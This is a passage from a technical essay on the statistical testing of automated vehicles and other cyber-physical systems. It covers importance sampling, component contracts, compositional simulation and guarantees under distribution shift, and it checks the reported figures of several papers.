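This is the source of the often-quoted acceleration factor of 2,000 to 20,000, but importance weighting accounts for only part of it. For conflicts, weighting reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the driving between lane changes, which occurred once every 7.64 miles. Any simulation that starts just before the lane change has the same advantage. The count of 364 excludes at least 1,000 more lane changes used to find the sampling distribution.

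In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) fitted separate curves to the body and the tail of the data. Ordinary lane changes make up nearly all of the data, so they dominate the fit of a single curve, which can then be badly wrong in the tail. With separate curves, they estimated a crash probability of 7.4 in ten million per lane change using 7,840 simulations, compared with 55 million for direct sampling. That is a factor of 7,000, or about 1,700 counting the 24,000 simulations used in the search. They also noticed that the search can reduce the share of tests in some range to zero and then never test that range again, so they suggested a minimum share, such as 1%.

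The crash mileage in the 2016 paper implies about 6.7 crashes per million lane changes, nine times the 2017 figure, although both papers used the same recordings. The fitted curves differed, and the simulated cars may have too. The narrow confidence intervals don't account for either difference. Weighting adjusts the results to the traffic distribution the tester chooses as the target, and Yan and colleagues stress that the crash rate is accurate only if that distribution is.

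Later work extended the method to longer interactions. In a lane change, the researchers draw the random values once. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, instead draw a new acceleration for the car ahead at every time step, and report that their evaluation is 300 to 100,000 times faster. With a new draw at every step, the weight of a run is the product of one factor per step, and these weights can quickly become very uneven across runs. The driver from the previous section brakes hard with a probability of 0.001 per second. Reweighting runs with this driver to a driver with a probability of 0.01 leaves an effective sample size of about 10% of the number of runs if each lasts 30 seconds, 1% if each lasts one minute, and practically nothing if each lasts five minutes.

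*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system and computes with logarithms because products of this kind cause numerical problems. In the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues alter only one car at a time, so the factors for all other cars cancel and the product stays manageable. The same remedy helped in Owen's software project, which changed only the tasks that mattered.

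### What to publish

With results for each condition, readers can apply their own priors. A report on the invented component could contain this table, based on 1,000 tests in each kind of weather:

| Weather | Tests | Failures | 95% interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Snow | 1,000 | 200 | 17.6% to 22.6% |

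A reader in a city with 70% dry weather, 25% rain and 5% snow would calculate a failure probability of 0.7 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 3%. Using the upper ends of the three intervals gives about 4%, so the satisfaction probability is at least 0.959. Each upper end has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so this bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence. The reader can calculate all of this without new simulations or access to the component.

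*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also splits the overall failure probability by scenario type. It notes that testers normally draw the scenarios within a type from a distribution chosen for efficiency. When they do, the published rate for each type needs weighting too. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requires the likelihood of every sampled scenario.

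*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites RAVE, a checklist for studies of crash data from real roads. Under RAVE, researchers should match crashes with the miles driven and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. Simulation studies can meet this standard more easily because the tester knows every condition exactly.

Choosing the conditions is harder than filling in the table. The snow result of 0.80 still depends on the speeds and gaps in the snowy scenes, so readers whose drivers slow down more in snow cannot use it as it stands. Adding speed and gap to the table would soon leave most cells with too few tests. A tester can avoid fixing the conditions in advance by publishing the sampled values, the probability of the draw and the outcome for each test, along with the scenario program and the version of Scenic that ran it.

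## What does the scenario distribution do to contracts on single components?

A trace meets a contract whenever the contract's assumption fails, whatever the component does, and the scenario program determines how often that happens. With assumption A and guarantee G, the satisfaction probability is therefore

P(contract) = 1 − P(A) · P(G fails | A).

Suppose a camera's contract assumes that a car is driving less than 80 meters ahead and guarantees an accurate estimate of the distance. If 10% of scenes contain such a car and the camera is accurate in 60% of those, the contract scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. With the same camera, the contract would score 0.80 if half of the scenes contained such a car and 0.60 if all of them did.

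*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) already treats a contract as this kind of implication, which works well for proofs because a proof covers every trace in which the assumption holds, however rare. A probability gives rare traces little weight, so a component can get a high score from scenes that never test it.

Chip designers know an extreme form of this problem. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) describe a specification that every request must eventually get an acknowledgment, in a design where no request ever arrives. The design meets the specification however it would handle a request. They cite researchers at IBM who found that when a new hardware design first went through formal verification, typically 20% of specifications passed in this empty way, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem.

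Usually only some of the passes in a simulation study are empty, so the tester has to count them. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a contract one of three verdicts: idle if the assumption fails, active if the assumption and guarantee both hold, and failed if the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't. The camera above is idle in 90% of traces, active in 6% and failed in 4%. Its contract score is the idle and active shares combined, or 96%, but its accuracy when a car is ahead is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

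That conditional figure belongs in the report next to the 0.96, with its own confidence interval. Only about 100 of the 1,000 traces contain a car ahead, so the 95% interval for the conditional accuracy runs from 50% to 70%, compared with 94.6% to 97.1% for the contract score. If the tester has saved the traces, finding the ones with no car ahead takes no new simulations. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) derives from the specification a second formula stating that the precondition never occurs, and classes every trace that satisfies this formula as vacuous.

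### Tests, proofs and assumptions in ScenicProver

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract. Simulated tests give a lower bound on the probability that the component meets the contract. A proof checked by the program Lean 4 gives a probability of 1 under every scenario program. The user can also assume a contract, with a stated probability and confidence, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it.

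For two components with lower bounds p₁ and p₂, the tool gives the combined system a bound of

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If the perception system breaks its contract in at most 4.41% of traces and the brakes break theirs in at most 1%, then at least one of them does so in at most 5.41%. Both contracts therefore hold in at least 94.59% of traces. This union bound applies whether or not the failures fall on the same traces. Multiplying the two success probabilities would raise the figure to 94.63%, but would require independence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with contracts between AI agents, lists independence separately from its logical conditions. It requires that, once the handoff between two agents has succeeded, the second agent's chance of meeting its contract does not depend on whether the first met its own. In driving, weather easily breaks this kind of condition, because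 the same rain can blur a camera and lengthen the braking distance.

Vin and colleagues do assume a different kind of independence, between the pieces of evidence, which lets them multiply the confidence levels. Two bounds at 99.9% confidence then give a combined bound at 99.8%. The assumption would fail if both bounds came from the same traces, but the tester could add the two 0.1% risks of error instead and still have 99.8% confidence. The imported evidence matters more, because the brakes' 99% in the braking study is an assumption, which Vin and colleagues justify by saying that outside tests could establish it.

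### Scenes that need no simulation

The car in the braking study uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's estimate is guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.1 meters if the car ahead is at least 1.8 meters wide, and the laser's has the same guarantee if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is also accurate to within 0.1 meters, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this step in Lean. Scenes that meet both conditions are called covered scenes below.

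To use the proof, they introduce an operation called weak merge, which joins one contract for the covered scenes with another for the rest:

p = p₁ · P(covered) + p₂ · (1 − P(covered)).

The proof makes p₁ equal to 1. In practice, the tool draws a scene and checks the weather and the width of the car ahead. If the proof covers the scene, the tool counts it as a pass without simulating it, so all the computing time goes to the other scenes.

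The 2026 revision of the paper adds a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 meter from the wall and the floor, and must move closer when it is far away. Its covered scenes have good satellite reception and wind below certain limits. Both studies had eight hours of simulation per method:

| | Braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered scenes | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound from simulating all scenes | 91.55% | 99.61% |
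| Lower bound with weak merge | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone never failed, so its bounds depend only on the number of scenes. Simulating everything gave 1,752 passes. With weak merge, the tool simulated 1,738 flights and counted another 1,980 covered scenes as passes. The entire gain comes from this larger total of 3,718.

The 35% and the 53% come from the scenario programs. The 35% depends on the probabilities of each kind of weather and each car width, and the 53% depends on those of wind and satellite reception. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of the scenes outside the covered conditions. With 35% of scenes covered, its overall success rate is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.935. If the weather weights are changed so that 70% of scenes are covered, the rate rises to 0.97 and the failure rate falls by more than half, although no component has changed. If the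 drone's program had produced 90% covered scenes, the same 1,738 flights would have counted as 17,380 passes and given a bound of 99.96%.

Readers can correct for this if they know the result outside the covered conditions, which for the car's perception system is a lower bound of 93.34%. In a place where only 10% of scenes meet the sensor conditions, the perception bound would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9334, or about 94.0%, instead of the reported 95.59%. This assumes the remaining scenes keep the same mix of rain, snow and narrow cars.

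### Do the covered scenes really pass?

The detailed results of the braking study raise a doubt about the covered scenes. When the tool simulated all scenes, the perception system met its contract in 3,374 of 3,594 counted traces (93.9%), and the upper bound of the 99.9% interval was 95.1%. With weak merge, it met the contract in 5,322 of 5,519 (96.4%), and the lower bound at the same confidence level was 95.59%. These intervals do not overlap, although they should, because both runs estimate the same probability for the same contract and scenario file.

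The two results are consistent only if about 7.5% of the covered scenes failed when the tool simulated them, compared with 5.4% of the others. That would be odd, because the sensors should work best in covered scenes. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks the guarantee that the proof assumes, or some setting differed between the two runs.

If covered scenes always passed, simulating everything for eight hours should have given a bound of about 94.4%, and weak merge would have added only 0.2 percentage points instead of 3. Simulating 100 covered scenes would be a quick way to check this, because at a failure rate of 7.5%, the chance of seeing no failure among them is less than one in 2,000.

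A second difficulty concerns the contract for the whole car, which guarantees that the distance to the car ahead always stays above 5 meters. It assumes, among other things, that the car stays in a lane, that both cars' speeds never exceed 5.4 (no unit appears in the printed contract), and that the distance changes at every step by exactly the relative speed. ScenicProver counts failed assumptions for contracts that it tests, but this one is derived from others, and the printed result gives no frequency for its assumptions. The probability that the assumption and the guarantee both hold is

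P(A and G) = P(contract) − P(A fails).

If the assumptions failed in 30% of traces, the bound of 94.59% would ensure a safe distance in only 64.59% of them. Even a rounding error in the simulator would break the assumption about the distance if that assumption were taken literally. A car that swerves out of its lane also meets the contract, because it violates the assumption about lanes.

Idle traces can also go unnoticed under the tested perception contract. The contract has no formal assumption, but its guarantee applies only while the car is behind another car. A run with no car ahead would therefore count as an ordinary pass, and the number of failed assumptions would still be zero.

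The bound can also be too pessimistic. An error of 11 centimeters at a single step breaks the perception contract, yet the car may still brake in time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* points out that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when a component violates them. It models the component's behavior with probabilities instead, so a harmless error need not count as a system failure.

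### Why component results need a shared distribution

The rule p₁ + p₂ − 1 is valid only if both bounds apply to the same distribution of traces, however well each component was tested. Suppose the 99% for the brakes came from a dry test track, and the brakes meet their contract in only 85% of wet runs. If 40% of the program's scenes are wet, the correct figure for the brakes is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 93.4%. Combined with the perception bound of 95.59%, this gives about 89.0% for the system instead of 94.59%.

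A component's inputs depend on the other components as well as on the scenario program, so using the same program for both is not enough. The controller receives the distance that the perception system reports. The controller then decides how fast the car drives and how closely it follows, which determines what the camera sees a moment later. In Vin and colleagues' definition, the trace distribution therefore depends on the whole system as well as on the program.

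This limits one promised advantage of working with components, which is that engineers need to retest only the component they changed. Suppose the perception system fails in 1% of runs in which the car keeps its distance and in 10% of runs in which it follows closely. If the controller follows closely in 10% of runs, the perception system fails in 1.9% of all runs. A new controller that follows closely in 50% of runs raises this to 5.5%, even though the perception system is unchanged. Proofs that cover every possible trace remain valid after such a change, but engineers need to rerun the tests of unchanged components or apply the importance weights described in the previous section to the old results.

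### Assembling a long drive from short scenarios

A related method divides the scenario instead of the car. For example, a drive along a straight road and through an intersection consists of two primitive scenarios. Engineers could simulate each one once and reuse the results for many routes. The difficulty is that the speeds and positions of cars arriving at the intersection depend on the straight road.

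*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that simulates the first part of a scenario until the distribution of its end states settles, then draws the starting states of the next part from that distribution. In the paper's example, a car follows another to an intersection, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight. The drive up to the intersection needs to be simulated only once for all three continuations. In one case study, the method needed on average half as many simulation steps as simulating whole drives. It works only for specifications that can be judged from the current state alone, such as a distance that must stay between 5 and 15 meters.

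Pomalapally and colleagues later removed this restriction. Their "Tollgate" specification, introduced earlier, forbids more than three consecutive slow steps. A car that leaves the straight road after two slow steps can afford only one more at the intersection. The method therefore carries the monitor's state, here the number of slow steps so far, across the join. If μ(q) is the probability of being in monitor state q at the end of one part, the probability of state q′ after the next part is

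μ′(q′) = Σ μ(q) · P(the next part leads from q to q′).

(As printed, the paper's formula divides by the number of traces that end in q′, which would make every unweighted probability 1. The intended divisor is presumably the number of all traces that start in q.)

All primitive scenarios can run in parallel, each from its own starting distribution. The simulated starts at the intersection may therefore differ from the states in which cars leave the straight road. To correct for this, the method weights each intersection trace by the density of its starting state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by its density among the simulated starts. It estimates both densities by kernel density estimation. Suppose half of the intersection runs start fast and half start slow, with pass rates of 90% and 50%. If 80% of cars leave the straight road fast, the weights are 1.6 for fast starts and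 0.4 for slow ones, and the estimated pass rate rises from 70% to 82%.

The weights cannot correct for cars that arrive in states from which no intersection run started. The method also assumes that the driving policy acts only on the current state, which excludes a system that remembers earlier images unless that memory is part of the state. The binomial bounds do not apply to the result because density estimates are exact only in the limit of many traces.

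Pomalapally and colleagues tested seven routes against four specifications, 28 pairs in all. They compared estimates based on 1,000 traces per primitive scenario with direct simulation using 1,000 traces per route. The two differed by 3.9 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in eight pairs. The largest difference, 11.6 points, was for a specification that requires sustained steering at some point, tested on a route that shuffles a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. The paper attributes this difference to starting states that did not overlap enough.

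The method is appealing because it generates traces quickly. In 15 minutes, it produced on average 14.6 times as many traces as direct simulation, because primitive scenarios are short and ran in parallel. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. When both methods used the same total computing time, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039.

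But each method had its own reference, namely its own estimate with 1,000 traces, so an error that the compositional method makes at every sample size doesn't count against it. Measuring both against the 1,000 directly simulated traces changes the comparison:

| Average distance from direct simulation with 1,000 traces | Compositional, 15 minutes | Direct, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Five routes in a fixed order | 0.038 | 0.019 |
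| Two routes with a random choice or order | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| All seven routes | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Direct simulation was twice as accurate on the fixed routes. The compositional method did better on the random routes, where direct simulation produced only 20 to 49 traces in the time allowed. The compositional method's clearest advantage is therefore that an engineer can reuse the primitive traces to get a rough estimate for a new route without running it.

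### Results that cannot share one distribution

Reuse works only if "intersection" refers to the same distribution everywhere, and the published results show that it did not. The Tollgate score on the route with a random choice is 0.980, but the 0.675 for a straight road followed by an intersection would limit it to at most 0.892 if the options were equally likely.

The route with a random order has the same problem, with a larger gap. Every run includes all three elements, and an early violation fails the whole run. Two of the six possible orders begin with the intersection, so their pass rate cannot exceed 0.675. One begins with the roundabout and then the curve, a sequence that scored 0.431 after a straight road. Even if every run in the other three orders passed, the average would be at most 0.797, but the reported value is 0.915.

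The weights and preconditions described in Scenic's *Composing Scenarios* could make the choice unequal and raise these limits, but a result of 0.980 would require the intersection to appear in at most about 6% of runs. The compositional estimate of 0.958 also exceeds its limit, which is 0.902 as implied by the compositional estimate for the intersection, and the paper's formula weights the options equally. The rows of the table therefore cannot share one distribution.

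The trace counts also suggest separate sets of runs. In the 15-minute test, the estimates for the two random routes used at most 312 primitive traces, while those for the other routes used more than 12,000.

The two sets of directly simulated runs on the shuffled route also give different results. One specification requires the car to drive fast, then slowly, then fast again. The policy met it in 32.5% of the 1,000 reference traces but in 51.3% of the 76 traces from a one-hour test. That gap is 18.8 percentage points, while sampling error with 76 traces should rarely exceed 11. Pomalapally and colleagues count the gap as an error of direct simulation caused by too few traces, and it contributes to the compositional method's lead on the random routes. If the two sets of runs came from different distributions, that part of the lead isn't evidence that the compositional method is better.

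As a partial safeguard, ScenicProver prints a hash, a short number computed from the scenario file, beside each test result. If the hashes differ, a reader can see that two results may not belong together. Matching hashes are weaker evidence that they do, because the simulator or the components can change while the file stays the same. The two braking runs with conflicting results for the perception system have the same hash.

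## Can a guarantee hold when the priors are wrong?

A tester who doesn't know how often it snows may still know that snow falls in at most 10% of scenes. The tester can then replace the single prior with the set of all distributions that respect such limits. The satisfaction probability becomes an interval from the lowest to the highest value that any prior in the set gives. Statisticians call the set a credal set and the two ends of the interval the lower and upper probability. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) explains these terms and repeats an old argument for using sets, that a single distribution cannot separate indifference from ignorance. With equal weights on dry weather, rain and snow, the component from the earlier weather table has a satisfaction probability of 0.913, whether the tester has measured equal shares or knows nothing about the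 weather. A tester who knows nothing can instead use the set of all possible priors, and the resulting interval, from 0.80 to 0.99, shows that ignorance.

Suppose weather records support narrower limits, with dry weather between 0.7 and 0.9, rain between 0.05 and 0.25, and snow between 0 and 0.1. The component still meets its contract with probability 0.99 in dry weather, 0.95 in rain and 0.80 in snow. To find the lower end, the tester gives the worst weather as much probability as the limits allow, then the second worst. Snow gets 0.1. Rain could have 0.25, but dry weather needs at least 0.7, so only 0.2 is left for rain:

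0.7 · 0.99 + 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.80 = 0.963.

For the upper end, dry weather gets 0.9, rain gets the remaining 0.1 and snow gets nothing:

0.9 · 0.99 + 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.986.

The component therefore meets a requirement of 0.95 under every prior in the set, if the three conditional results are exact. But each result comes from 1,000 tests in one kind of weather, so it has sampling error. Combining the worst prior with the upper ends of the three 95% intervals for the failure probability lowers 0.963 to 0.951. Combining the best prior with the lower ends raises 0.986 to 0.992. We can be at least 85% confident that all three intervals are correct, and therefore that the range from 0.951 to 0.992 is too. More tests would narrow this range only to 0.963 to 0.986.

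The limits also constrain each other. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, give a rule for tightening them. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits for condition i, then

max(lᵢ, 1 − Σ uⱼ) ≤ P(i) ≤ min(uᵢ, 1 − Σ lⱼ),

where the sums run over all other conditions. The weather limits above are already as tight as possible. If new records raised the minimum for dry weather to 0.88, snow could have at most 1 − 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.07, although nobody had measured snow again. The lower end of the satisfaction probability would rise to about 0.975.

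### How much snow the component can tolerate

The tester can also calculate how wrong a prior would have to be to change the verdict. Let s be the share of snow, and suppose that dry weather and rain keep the proportions of the mild climate, 0.85 to 0.13. Without snow, the component then fails in 1.53% of scenes. It just meets a requirement of 0.95 when

0.20 · s + 0.0153 · (1 − s) = 0.05,

which gives s ≈ 0.188. The component passes as long as snow makes up less than 18.8% of scenes, or about 13% if the tester uses the upper ends of the failure intervals. A reader only has to decide whether the local share of snow is below this value, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

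The break-even share depends on how the other scenes are split between dry and rainy weather. It is 21% if they are all dry and 11.8% if they are half dry and half rainy. If they are all rainy, it is zero, because the component already fails in 5% of rainy scenes. A report that gives a break-even share therefore has to give the split as well.

### Uncertain values and uncertain dependence

Gaps and speeds take continuous values, and a tester may not know how they depend on each other. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues describe each feature by an interval belief structure, a list of ranges with a minimum and a maximum probability for each. The structure does not specify how the probability is spread within a range. Suppose the gap to the next car lies between 5 and 15 meters with probability 0.1 to 0.2, between 15 and 30 meters with probability 0.3 to 0.5, and between 30 and 50 meters with probability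 0.4 to 0.6. The probability of a gap below 20 meters is then at least 0.1, because only the first range lies entirely below 20. It is at most 0.6, because the third range has a probability of at least 0.4 and all gaps in the second range could be below 20 meters.

They use copulas to describe the dependence between features. A copula C(u, v) gives the probability that one feature is in the lowest fraction u of its values while another is in the lowest fraction v. If the features are independent, C(u, v) = uv. The tester gives lower and upper limits for the copula instead of choosing a single one. Suppose a braking system fails exactly when the gap is among the shortest 20% and the road is among the most slippery 10%. As in the earlier example of rain and night driving, a tester who knows nothing about the dependence can only say that the failure probability is between 0 and 10%. A tester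 who knows that short gaps are no rarer on slippery roads than on other roads can raise the lower limit to 2%, the value under independence, but the upper limit stays at 10%.

The method carries these limits through a neural network layer by layer. It gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output, valid for every input distribution that fits the limits. The user controls the size of this set of distributions by choosing the limits on the probabilities and on the copula. Because the calculation uses no random samples, the bounds need no confidence level. The method requires a feed-forward network with known weights, so it suits a single controller network better than a complete car in a black-box simulator. It can also take a lot of computation. Summing six inputs exactly, with ten ranges each, produces a million combinations of ranges unless the tester merges some of them.

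### Every distribution within a given distance

Limits on weather protect only against changes in the weather. To cover changes that nobody has listed, a tester can allow every distribution D′ within some distance ε of the sampled distribution D. Many methods measure this distance with an f-divergence,

D_f(D′, D) = E[f(w)],

where the average runs over traces drawn from D, and w is each trace's importance weight, its probability under D′ divided by its probability under D. The function f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The formula requires D to include every trace that D′ can produce.

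With total variation, the satisfaction probability can fall by at most ε. The component scores 0.981 in the mild climate, and every prior that fits the weather limits lies within 0.15 of that climate. The lowest satisfaction probability depends on what else the set contains:

| Set of distributions | Lowest satisfaction probability |
|---|---|
| The weather limits | 0.963 |
| Any mix of the three kinds of weather within 0.15 | 0.952 |
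| Any distribution of traces within 0.15 | 0.831 |

In the third row, the extra 15% of traces could all be failures, for example because of mud on the lens. This guarantee covers far more changes than the first one, but the component would no longer meet its requirement.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses such a set to monitor a system while it runs. The specification is in signal temporal logic (STL), which gives each trace a score that is positive if the trace meets the specification. The monitor observes the first part of a run, predicts the rest and computes the predicted score. It then subtracts a bound on the prediction error, calculated from traces recorded during design. If the result is still positive, the run meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability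 the user accepts.

Ordinary conformal prediction takes this bound from the ranked errors of past traces, and the robust version takes a higher rank. In one example, an F-16 has to stay above 60 feet, and δ is 0.2. The researchers added noise to a simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the design data and 3.5 feet for deployment, and used a radius of 0.142. With 2,000 design traces, the ordinary bound is the 1,601st smallest error and the robust bound is the 1,885th. They repeated the experiment 50 times. When they applied the two bounds directly to the score, only the robust one held in the intended 80% of test runs.

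The method assumes independent design traces and a deployment distribution that really lies within the radius. With total variation, the radius also has to be smaller than δ. The number of design traces must be at least

(1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε).

For δ = 0.05, the minimum is 19 traces if nothing has changed, 99 for a radius of 0.04 and 999 for a radius of 0.049. At a radius of 0.05, no number of traces is enough. If a component is allowed to fail in only one trace in a thousand, the simulated and real distributions have to agree to within 0.001, which is hard to establish for any real road.

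Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to the region a system will stay in. They train a neural network to predict traces from their starting states, calculate every trace the network can predict, and widen the resulting region by a robust bound on the prediction error. If the region contains a simulated trace with probability 0.95, it contains a real one with probability at least 0.95 minus the radius. The user chooses the radius and the type of divergence.

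They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter and on an unstable mathematical system, the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. For each test, they increased the noise until the distance came close to the chosen radius. The last two columns show how often the error bound held:

| Test | Radius | Guaranteed | Robust bound | Ordinary bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
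| Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The ordinary error bound missed its target every time. For the quadcopter, however, the final region contained all 10,000 test traces with either bound, because other steps of the calculation had already made it very wide. The robust correction made a practical difference only for the Van der Pol system, where it raised the share of traces inside the region from 56.5% to 95.9%.

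Hashemi and colleagues name the Wasserstein distance, described earlier, as an alternative. It can support a guarantee even when the simulated and real values don't overlap. The total variation distance is 1 in that case and gives no guarantee. The tester has to know how much the outcome can change when the input changes. Suppose the smallest distance between two cars during a run changes by at most 2 meters for each meter of initial gap, and the simulated and real gap distributions differ by a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 meters. Then at most 2 · 0.1/4, or 5%, of runs can lose 4 meters or more of that smallest distance. If 99% of simulated runs pass with at least 4 meters to spare, at least 94% of real runs pass. The calculation fails for a system that suddenly changes its behavior at some gap, because there is no such limit on how much its outcome can change.

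### Several networks in place of one

Another way to build a set is to train several models on the same test results, as Dutta and colleagues do in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as an active sampling approach. In general, an imprecise network gives a range of predictions instead of one, and the width of the range can guide the next tests. Suppose three networks predict failure probabilities of 2%, 3% and 15% for snowy scenes at dusk, but all predict about 1% for dry scenes at noon. The tester learns more from another run in snow at dusk, because the predictions differ more there.

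The range is a guarantee only if it contains the true failure probability. Three networks trained on tests without snow may all predict 1% for snowy scenes, because none has learned how snow affects failures. With networks, the engineer controls the size of the set less directly, by choosing the number of networks, their designs and their training data.

### Who chooses the radius?

One objection is that these methods replace an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary radius. A developer who wants to pass could choose 0.02, and a cautious regulator could choose 0.2. The research partly supports this objection. Zhao and colleagues say the radius can serve as a "tuning parameter in practice", and Hashemi and colleagues fixed the radius first and then built deployment conditions to fit it. Their experiments show that the bounds hold when the radius is right, but they don't show how to find the right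 radius.

One reply is to estimate the radius from deployment data. Zhao and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a person. During design, the box started at a random point in a 20-centimeter square. For deployment, they moved the square 1 centimeter along each axis, so the distance between the two distributions of starting points was 0.0975. They then compared the errors in the predicted scores for 800 traces from each distribution and estimated a distance of 0.051 between the error distributions, which is the only distance the guarantee needs. The smaller value is plausible because reducing each trace to a single number cannot increase the distance between the distributions.

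The guarantee doesn't account for error in the estimate itself, though. Two samples of 800 from the same distribution, sorted into ten equally likely bins, would appear about 0.06 apart on average by chance alone. The kernel density estimates in the study smooth out some of this noise but not all of it. The team also left out runs where the arm failed to grasp the box, so the result applies only to successful grasps.

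Estimating the distance can also take so much data that the bound is no longer needed. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 traces from each distribution, and anyone with that many real traces could estimate the failure probability directly. A radius is more useful when it comes from earlier projects, for example if ten previous systems all differed from their simulations by less than 0.03.

Another reply is to find the radius at which the verdict changes, as in the calculation for snow. For the component in the mild climate, that radius is 0.031 if any trace may change and, as calculated earlier, about 0.16 if only the weather may change. These values don't depend on a chosen radius, so a developer cannot improve them by choosing a smaller one. Someone still has to judge whether the real distance is below them.

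This judgment is easier to make about a single named feature, such as snow, than about the distribution of all traces. If 30 of 1,000 drives sampled independently over a whole year were snowy, the upper end of a 95% interval for the share of snowy drives would be 4.3%, far below the break-even share of about 13%.

### Checking the place of use against the model

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a guarantee that covers a set of distributions with a later check that the deployment environment fits that set. The method has three steps, each with its own parameter.

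The first step is to build a simplified model, or abstraction. The engineer divides the system's possible states, such as its positions, into tiles. For each tile, the engineer records many outputs of the perception system and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each output. These intervals define an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each step has a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. The parameter α is the accepted risk that the intervals miss the true probabilities.

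In the second step, a program called a model checker looks for the worst case among all distributions that fit the intervals. It gives a lower bound of 1 − β on the satisfaction probability.

In the third step, the method starts from a uniform prior over each tile's possible output distributions and updates it with observations from traces in the new environment. It then draws many candidate distributions from the posterior. The share that fits inside the intervals from the first step is the tile's conformance, and the median over all tiles is the overall conformance, 1 − γ. The intended conclusion is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system meets its specification in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

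Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier. The agent knows its own position but sees the target's position with random errors. They used 576 tiles, 200 observations per tile and α = 0.05. The guaranteed success probability was 0.69 from the farthest starting point and 0.84 from the nearest one they list. They then collected 1,000 traces in each of 14 environments:

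| Environments | Error added to the target's position | Success rate | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 unchanged | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 10 changed | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 in each |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but the changed environments were easy to recognize because the researchers counted an environment as changed only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's range of 0.58 to 1. They left out environments with smaller errors because they could not label them as changed or unchanged. The test therefore doesn't show whether the check would detect a drop in the success rate from 100% to 70%.

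The guarantee also depends on the engineer's choice of tiles. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed success probability for the same agent was 0.036 with tile sides of 1 unit and 0.9998 with sides of 0.5. The 0.69 to 0.84 above also came from tiles with sides of 0.5 and the same α, so some other setting probably differed.

The stated 95% confidence also applies to only one tile at a time, because the algorithm as printed divides α among the possible outputs within a tile but not among the 576 tiles. Up to 287 tiles could have a conformance of zero without lowering the median, and these could be the tiles next to the barrier. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with few observations get very low values, but they state their theorem for a more cautious version that uses the lowest tile's value. Even that value can overstate the probability that all tiles conform. If 576 independent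 tiles each conformed with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them conformed would be only 0.3%.

The check can detect a change in how often the perception system makes each error, but only in states that the new traces visit. To measure those errors, the engineer needs the true state at every step, which a car on a public road doesn't record by itself. The method also assumes that the control loop is known, so it would not detect longer braking distances on a wet road if the camera worked as before.

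Errors that last for a whole drive can also escape the check, because the model draws a new perception error at every step. Suppose a camera misjudges the distance in 10% of all steps. If the errors are independent, it misjudges three given steps in a row one time in a thousand. If the errors occur because low sun blinds the camera for entire drives, it misjudges all three in one drive out of ten. Both cases could have the same number of errors per tile, and the conformance would then be the same.
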